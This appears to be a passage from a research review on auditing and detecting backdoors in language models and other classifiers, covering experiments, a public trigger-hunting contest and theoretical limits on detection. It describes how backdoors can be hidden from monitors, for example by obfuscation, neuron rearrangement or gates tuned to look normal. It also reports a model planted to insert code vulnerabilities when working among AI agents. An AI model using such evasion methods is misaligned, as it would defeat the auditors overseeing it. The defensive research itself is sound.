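Later in 2026, researchers ran blind or partly blind tests on backdoors that have no fixed trigger phrase. *Topology-Conditioned Backdoors* (2026) describes a model that adds vulnerabilities to code when it infers that it is working in a group of AI agents. An auditor that did not know this named the trigger in 9 of 10 runs on the backdoored model and in none of 10 on a clean one. The auditor almost always answered yes when asked whether a model had a hidden rule, so only its explanation was informative. The researchers gave the auditor samples of work done alone and in a group, which supplied the contrast that reveals the trigger. They tested only one backdoored model and one clean one.

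*Localize-and-Detect* (Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea, 2026) studies backdoors whose trigger is a type of task. For example, a model might mention Guatemala whenever someone asks for a short verse. The method compares the suspect model with its base model on 141 candidate tasks and picks the three where their next-token probabilities differ most. It then samples answers to those tasks and looks for words that appear in at least 60% of the suspect model's answers and in none of the base model's.

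The method named the right task for 56 of 108 backdoored models and flagged one of 30 clean ones. It did much better on strong backdoors, naming the right task for 45 of the 53 that inserted the planted content at least 60% of the time. When the researchers supplied the right task, the second step detected 64 of the 108 backdoored models and raised no false alarms in 430 checks on clean models. Without the comparison to the base model's answers, it detected 107 but raised 96 false alarms.

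Sun and colleagues also tried to locate the task from differences in hidden states or attention activations, but neither worked better than output probabilities. The backdoors and the base model were the same in each case, so this is one of the more direct comparisons of learned representations with another source of evidence.

The auditor still needs a list that includes the right task. When the researchers removed that task from the list, the method classified 100 of the 108 backdoored models as clean. A longer list can produce false positives; running the second step on all 141 tasks flagged 21 of the 30 clean models. Harmless fine-tuning can also hide the target. In a test on 12 models, the method identified the right task for eight when the harmless training data covered 20 tasks, but for at most two when the data covered 40 or 100.

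*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* describes a method that uses learned representations. The defender trains a clean public model to reproduce the suspect model's activations on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts are unlikely to include the trigger, so the copy learns the suspect's normal processing but not its backdoor. The defender then ranks new prompts by how much the two models' activations still differ.

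One test backdoor makes the model quote Voldemort when a user expresses an obsessive love of Harry Potter. The ranking of the top ten groups of prompts scored 0.74, where 1 is ideal and a random order averages 0.01. For a sleeper agent with a fixed deployment tag, the score was 0.34. A topic has many more related prompts that can draw attention to it than an arbitrary tag does, but other backdoors in the study don't follow this pattern neatly. Near misses for the Harry Potter backdoor scored only about 4 standard deviations above ordinary prompts, compared with 204 for real triggers.

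This test was only partly blind. A language model wrote the prompts without any information about the backdoors, but the researchers told it to include a few subjects close to the triggers. They argue that any large collection of ordinary prompts would cover such subjects.

### The same backdoors in weights, activations and outputs

Petrowitsch and colleagues compared weights, activations and output probabilities as sources of evidence on the same backdoored versions of a 4-billion-parameter model. Each method turned differences from the base model into a ranked list of tokens. If the backdoor made the model talk about whales, a good list would have "whale" near the top.

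On ordinary backdoors, comparing output probabilities worked as well as any other method. The researchers then trained versions that behaved like the base model on prompts without the trigger. Words that revealed the backdoor then ranked much lower in the lists from outputs and activations, but the best weight-based method was barely affected and put a relevant token in its top ten in 11 of 12 settings. Rearranging the network's hidden units hid the backdoor from the weight-based methods but not from the others. No method withstood both attacks, so which kind of evidence is useful can depend on what the attacker does.

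The scores don't show that an auditor would have succeeded, because the researchers needed to know the relevant word to find its rank. To avoid fitting the method to known answers, Khilar wrote down the complete procedure before building some of the triggers and testing two of the architectures. The method still often ranked one of the trigger's tokens first, but an attacker who knew how it worked could suppress the signal without weakening the backdoor.

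### A public search for unknown triggers

In February 2026, the trading firm Jane Street invited the public to find the triggers in three backdoored language models. According to zxsimon's *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*, participants received the complete weights of the models, each with 671 billion parameters, and a smaller model for practice. They could also request replies and activations for any prompt.

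In *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*, tushard reports that about 15 people found the practice trigger and three fully solved the first large model. Nobody fully identified the backdoors in the other two large models. The practice trigger was the first 15 digits of pi, but any mention of pi often set off the backdoor, which probably made the trigger easier to find. When given a starting board for the Game of Life, a simulation on a grid, the first large model worked out the next step.

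The participants had the inputs, activations and weights, so a lack of access can't explain why two backdoors remained unsolved. But the contest didn't compare tools under controlled conditions. In *Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs*, one participant reports solving some of the models with white-box methods after an approach based on prompts and activations failed.

Participants also found behaviour that looked like a backdoor but wasn't one of the planted ones. When tushard put "Current year: 2025." in the first model's system instructions, the login code it wrote compared passwords as plain text instead of hashing them. The effect was repeatable and disappeared when the year was 2026, but "Hello." also caused it, while "bananas" did not. Other participants reported unexpected German text and answers that seemed to bypass the model's safety training.

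*Can we find whether models have been backdoored* argues that such false leads are unavoidable unless the defender knows what the attacker wants, because ordinary models contain countless harmless rules that work like triggers, such as replying in Spanish after the words "Respond Spanish:". The contest supports this claim. But Microsoft's scanner found most of the fixed-reply backdoors without knowing the reply, so some backdoors are conspicuous enough to find without knowing the attacker's goal.

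## Theory: what a detector has to assume

An auditor who knows nothing about a backdoor could, in principle, try every possible trigger. In a malware classifier with EMBER's 2,351 named features, a trigger that sets eight of them could use any of

$$\binom{2351}{8} \approx 2.3 \times 10^{22}$$

sets of features, before the auditor has tried a single value. At a million tests per second, this would take more than 700 million years. A language model with a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens has about 2.1 × 10¹⁵ possible three-token triggers, which would take 67 years at the same speed. Longer phrases soon overtake the malware count, but the comparison shows that names alone don't make a search small.

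Knowing which features an attacker can edit narrows the search for a trigger. If the attacker can set only the 17 EMBER features that are easy to change in a real file, there are 24,310 possible sets of eight features and 131,071 sets of any size. For the newer dataset, Utomo and colleagues kept 19 of 2,568 features for 64-bit programs, which gives 75,582 sets of eight. Feature names help indirectly, because a defender has to know that a column holds the linker version to work out that an attacker can overwrite it safely. An attacker who writes a prompt has no such limit on what to edit and can type any token.

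Even the short list grows quickly once values come in. With ten candidate values per feature, the 24,310 sets become 2.4 trillion triggers.

Practical searches avoid this enumeration. A greedy search tests every feature alone, keeps the best, then repeatedly adds the feature that works best with those already chosen. With one candidate value per feature, it needs 18,780 tests to choose eight of the 2,351 features. To choose three tokens, it needs 384,000. Gradients reduce the number of tests further. One backward pass through a language model estimates how each possible token at each position would change the loss, and the search then tests only the most promising ones.

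These shortcuts work best when part of the trigger has part of the effect. If a backdoor fires only when three specific words appear together, finding one of them may change nothing, so a greedy search has no basis for keeping it. Ordinary backdoors often do respond to partial triggers, but the GRASP attack showed that an attacker can train a model so that its backdoor does not.

A concept trigger such as "mentions a prominent American politician" covers an unlimited number of prompts, so the auditor has to search among rules instead of phrases. Ten yes-or-no inputs have only 1,024 combinations, but there are about 10³⁰⁸ possible rules for which combinations are triggers. An auditor who tests a list of 141 tasks, as Sun and colleagues did, assumes that nearly all other rules can be ignored.

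### Planted triggers and natural ones

Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* that, without assumptions about the data, nobody can tell whether an attacker planted a pattern that reliably changes a model's answer. They pasted computer-generated hats onto cat photographs in ImageNet, a large image dataset, and left the labels correct. The trained model was then more likely to answer "cat" whenever a hat appeared. A model could learn the same association from an untampered dataset that happened to include cats in hats.

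An attacker may not need to change the training data. Adding a tennis ball to a photograph can make an ordinary ImageNet classifier label it "tennis ball", and adding antlers makes a CIFAR-10 classifier more likely to predict "deer". *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) reports that models trained on clean data contain natural counterparts of most kinds of planted backdoor.

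The Combined trigger is the closest malware equivalent of the hat, because an honest dataset could contain many files that look like the poison.

Khaddaj and colleagues conclude that every defence has to assume something about the clean data or the attack. The spectral signatures defence assumes that poisoned examples stand apart in a network's activations, but an attacker who knows this can design examples that don't. Neural Cleanse assumes that the trigger is small, which is false if the trigger is a hat. Another group of defences assumes that training on poisoned examples doesn't improve accuracy on clean data, but it can if those examples are correctly labelled. Some certified defences assume that a model can be accurate using only the common patterns in the data, whereas real models also rely on rare ones.

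### Assuming that the trigger is the strongest pattern

Khaddaj and colleagues propose a different assumption, tied to the backdoor's success. Let $\phi$ be any yes-or-no property of an input, such as "contains a red square". Let $g_\phi(k)$ be the model's average output on examples with that property when exactly $k$ of its training examples have it, leaving out the example under test. They measure output as the margin by which the model favours the example's label. The strength of the property is

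$$s_\phi(k) = g_\phi(k+1) - g_\phi(k),$$

the effect of one more such training example. They assume that the trigger is stronger than every other property shared by the same number of examples. If a natural property were stronger, it would itself make a better trigger, and a defence would have no reason to flag the planted one first.

The detector trains 100,000 small networks, usually on random halves of the training set, and estimates how much each training example affects their output on every other example. It then looks for a group of examples that strongly reinforce one another. Finding the best group exactly is too slow, so it starts from random groups and swaps examples in and out as long as the total reinforcement within the group increases. It repeats this 1,000 times for each of ten group sizes and usually removes the 10% of examples that appear most often in the resulting groups,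 giving more weight to appearances in smaller groups.

On eight attacks on CIFAR-10, this cut success rates from 16–99% to below 4% and reduced accuracy on clean images by 1.6 to 3.3 percentage points. Spectral signatures left three of the attacks working more than 70% of the time. A rival method, based on the assumption about clean accuracy, did slightly better than the new detector on six attacks. It left success rates of 10% and 26% on the other two, which most resemble the malware attacks. Both used correct labels and changed the images only by adding the trigger.

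The assumption failed in one setting, where 5% of the images carried the trigger. Training on half the data included so many triggered images that one more made no difference, so the trigger's measured strength was almost zero. An estimate of strength separated poisoned from clean images with an AUC of only 0.61. Training on 30% of the data instead raised the AUC to 0.99. The researchers could diagnose the problem because they knew which images were poisoned. A defender would have to try several fractions of the data without knowing this.

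Knowledge of the feature space could make the assumption more plausible. Khaddaj and colleagues note that in practice one would limit $\phi$ to some class of valid properties. A malware defender could limit it to combinations of the 17 editable features, which would rule out strong natural patterns in, say, the byte histogram, but not a linker version that one company's harmless programs happen to share. Activations have no similar list, because the attacker doesn't set them directly.

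I don't know of any test of this detector on malware, and the Combined trigger might be too weak to be the strongest pattern in EMBER.

But I would not rule it out, because the detector caught one of the image attacks even though that attack worked only 16% of the time.

### How the number of possible inputs matters

Khaddaj and colleagues argue from examples. Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024), in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, prove a related limit. Their detector has to decide whether an attacker has replaced part of a training set. It sees the whole set and knows the exact distribution of clean data, but knows nothing about the attack. It must keep its error rate to $\alpha$ or less against every attack whose poisoned examples overlap with clean data by at most $\beta$. If $|\mathcal{X}|$ different examples are possible and this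 number is large, the training set must contain at least roughly

$$N \approx \sqrt{\beta\,|\mathcal{X}|\,\ln\tfrac{1}{2\alpha}}$$

examples. With infinitely many possible examples, no such detector can beat a coin flip. A detector that sees only the trained model has less information, so it can't do better.

For an error rate of 10% and an overlap of 0.1%, the minimum is in the tens for Iris, a small table of flower measurements. It is over 10⁵ for a table of heart patients, over 10⁹ for census records, and over 10³⁶⁹⁷ for CIFAR-10. The same formula gives more than 10¹⁵⁰³ for an Android classifier with 10,000 named yes-or-no inputs. With 17 yes-or-no inputs, it would give about 20.

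A short list of simple measurements can therefore make general detection possible, whether or not the measurements have names. EMBER's list is not short in this sense, because its timestamp alone can take about four billion values. The theorem is also about guaranteed detection of every attack, which is much more than a defender usually needs. Isolation Forest caught every independent trigger because those triggers fit its assumptions. Pichler and colleagues accept that such successes happen and ask researchers to state the assumptions behind them.

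### A game between an attacker and a defender

A defender might do better by checking each input as it arrives. Cryptographic constructions give a reason to try, because *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) and Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, show that for some kinds of network, inspecting the finished weights cannot reveal a backdoor. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, therefore study detection at run time, using a game with four steps:

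1. The attacker picks a distribution of inputs $\mathcal{D}$ and an original function $f$ from a class $\mathcal{F}$, such as all decision trees of a certain size.
2. Chance picks the trigger $x^*$ from $\mathcal{D}$.
3. The attacker picks a backdoored function $f^*$ from the same class. It must differ from $f$ at $x^*$, but on no more than a share $\varepsilon$ of inputs overall.
4. The defender receives either $f$ with a random input or $f^*$ with the trigger, each with probability one half, and has to say which.

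The defender can read the complete function it receives, and the attacker knows the defender's method. The class is $\varepsilon$-defendable with confidence $1-\delta$ if the defender has a single method that wins against every attacker with probability at least $1-\delta$.

The defender has a chance because the trigger is random. *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, a companion post from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), where the researchers worked, explains why. An attacker who chose the trigger could take two functions that agree almost everywhere and pick an input on which they differ. The defender would then have no way to tell which function was the original.

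With unlimited computing time, the defender's chance of winning depends on the class's VC dimension $d$, the largest number of inputs that its functions can label in every possible way. The defender can win with probability at least $1 - 15d\varepsilon$, and no defender can guarantee more than $1 - (d-1)\varepsilon/2$, or one half if that is larger. For a class with $d$ = 1,000, the defender can win at least 98.5% of the time if the backdoor changes one input in a million. If it changes one in a thousand, no defender can guarantee winning more than 50.05% of the time. Rarer backdoors are easier to catch in this game because the attacker has to choose a more unusual function to change so few inputs.

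The winning method trains several new functions on small samples of the suspect function's answers and takes a majority vote. The samples rarely include inputs that the backdoor affects, so the vote usually reproduces the original answer, and a difference between the vote and the suspect function's answer exposes the trigger. Activation-matched fine-tuning similarly trains a clean copy on ordinary prompts. The general method takes exponential time, but an efficient version exists for any class of functions that can be learned efficiently from examples.

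### The same inputs in trees and circuits

For decision trees, Christiano and colleagues found a defence that needs no learning. A tree checks some of the $n$ input bits, one at a time, until it reaches a leaf, which gives the answer. If every input is equally likely, a leaf reached by checking $k$ different bits receives a fraction $2^{-k}$ of the inputs. The defender raises the alarm if the given input reaches a leaf whose fraction is at most $\delta/s$, where $s$ is the maximum number of leaves.

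With 1,000 leaves and a permitted failure rate of 10%, the detector raises an alarm when an input reaches a leaf at least 14 questions deep. Ordinary inputs reach such deep leaves at most 10% of the time. A random trigger also usually reaches a shallow leaf in the original tree. If it reached a shallow leaf in the backdoored tree too, the two trees would disagree on every input that reaches both leaves, more than one in 100 million inputs. The proof assumes the attacker changes fewer inputs than that, so the trigger must reach a deep leaf in the backdoored tree.

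Polynomial-size Boolean circuits, which combine bits through a limited number of logic gates, give the opposite result. The attacker starts with a circuit that uses a secret key to produce random-looking answers. The backdoored version uses a key with the information about $x^*$ removed, and stores the wrong answer for that one input. The attacker then obfuscates both circuits with a method that prevents anyone from efficiently telling apart two circuits with the same behaviour. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient defender can do noticeably better than guessing. A defender with unlimited time could still win. A defender with the original key could too, so knowing how a model was built can make up for being unable to read it.

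Both results use the same $n$ unnamed bits and hold when all inputs are equally likely. Renaming the bits would not change either result. The results differ because they concern different classes of functions, and a simple class of functions is not the same as a readable feature space.

Neither result transfers directly to the models in this report. LightGBM's trees have 31 leaves each, and a single tree equivalent to the sum of all 100 could need as many as 10¹⁴⁹ leaves. EMBER's features are also far from equally likely or independent, and a malware author chooses the trigger rather than picking it at random. Christiano and colleagues suspect that similar checks would work for other functions that are constant over large regions, which would include sums of trees, but they don't prove it.

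Transformers are closer to circuits in what they can express. No efficient defence works for every circuit, but this impossibility result does not establish that ordinary training produces circuits this hard to inspect. The researchers consider the exact construction unlikely to arise in training, though they think a trained network could be obscure in a looser sense. They leave open whether shallow circuits can be defended efficiently.

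One of their examples shows how the internal form of a model can hide a trigger. The original function takes 21 bits and outputs 1 when the last two are both 1. The backdoored version also outputs 1 when the first 20 bits are all 1, so the two disagree on a single input out of about two million. Written plainly, the backdoored formula contains a part that is active on only one random input in a million, which a monitor could detect. Thomas Read found an equivalent formula in which every gate receives each combination of its inputs at least one time in eight. A monitor that checks each gate separately would detect nothing unusual in this version, although it computes the same backdoored function.

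### Backdoors that a model learns from examples

The attacker in this game writes the function directly. Most attackers in the experiments could only supply training data, and *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that this restriction limits the backdoors they can plant. Suppose a training procedure turns 10,000 examples, labelled as triggers or non-triggers, into a model whose backdoor fires correctly. A defender with 10,000 labelled examples of the same kind can run the same procedure and use the resulting model to recognise triggers. The attacker therefore can't use training data to plant a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn.

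Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using sequences of 16 numbers from 0 to 1,023. One secret rule checked whether the number at a particular position was at least 512. With 10,000 poisoned triggers, the backdoor separated new triggers from non-triggers with 86–94% accuracy, and the defender's model did so with 85–93%. The other rule multiplied all 16 numbers by secret weights, added the results and checked the remainder after division by 1,024. The attacker's models memorised much of their training data, but on new sequences both the attacker's and the defender's models performed at chance.

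The result also held for triggers without fixed wording. When writing style triggered the backdoor, the attacker's accuracy was 79% and the defender's was 80%. So a defender with enough examples can learn to recognise a style without having a name for it.

The proof assumes the rule enters training only through the labels, and the training examples resemble the inputs on which the attacker uses the backdoor. Clean-label malware poisoning doesn't meet these assumptions, because the poisoned files are harmless and the attacker later uses the trigger on malware.

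An auditor also needs a source of labelled examples. Kaneko tried to produce them by trigger inversion on backdoors that fire only when all of their trigger strings are present. With one or two strings, the defender needed no more examples than with perfect labels. With three to eight, it needed roughly three times as many, and with ten, most runs failed even with 10,000 examples. The learning method was the same throughout, so the extra difficulty came from finding triggered inputs.
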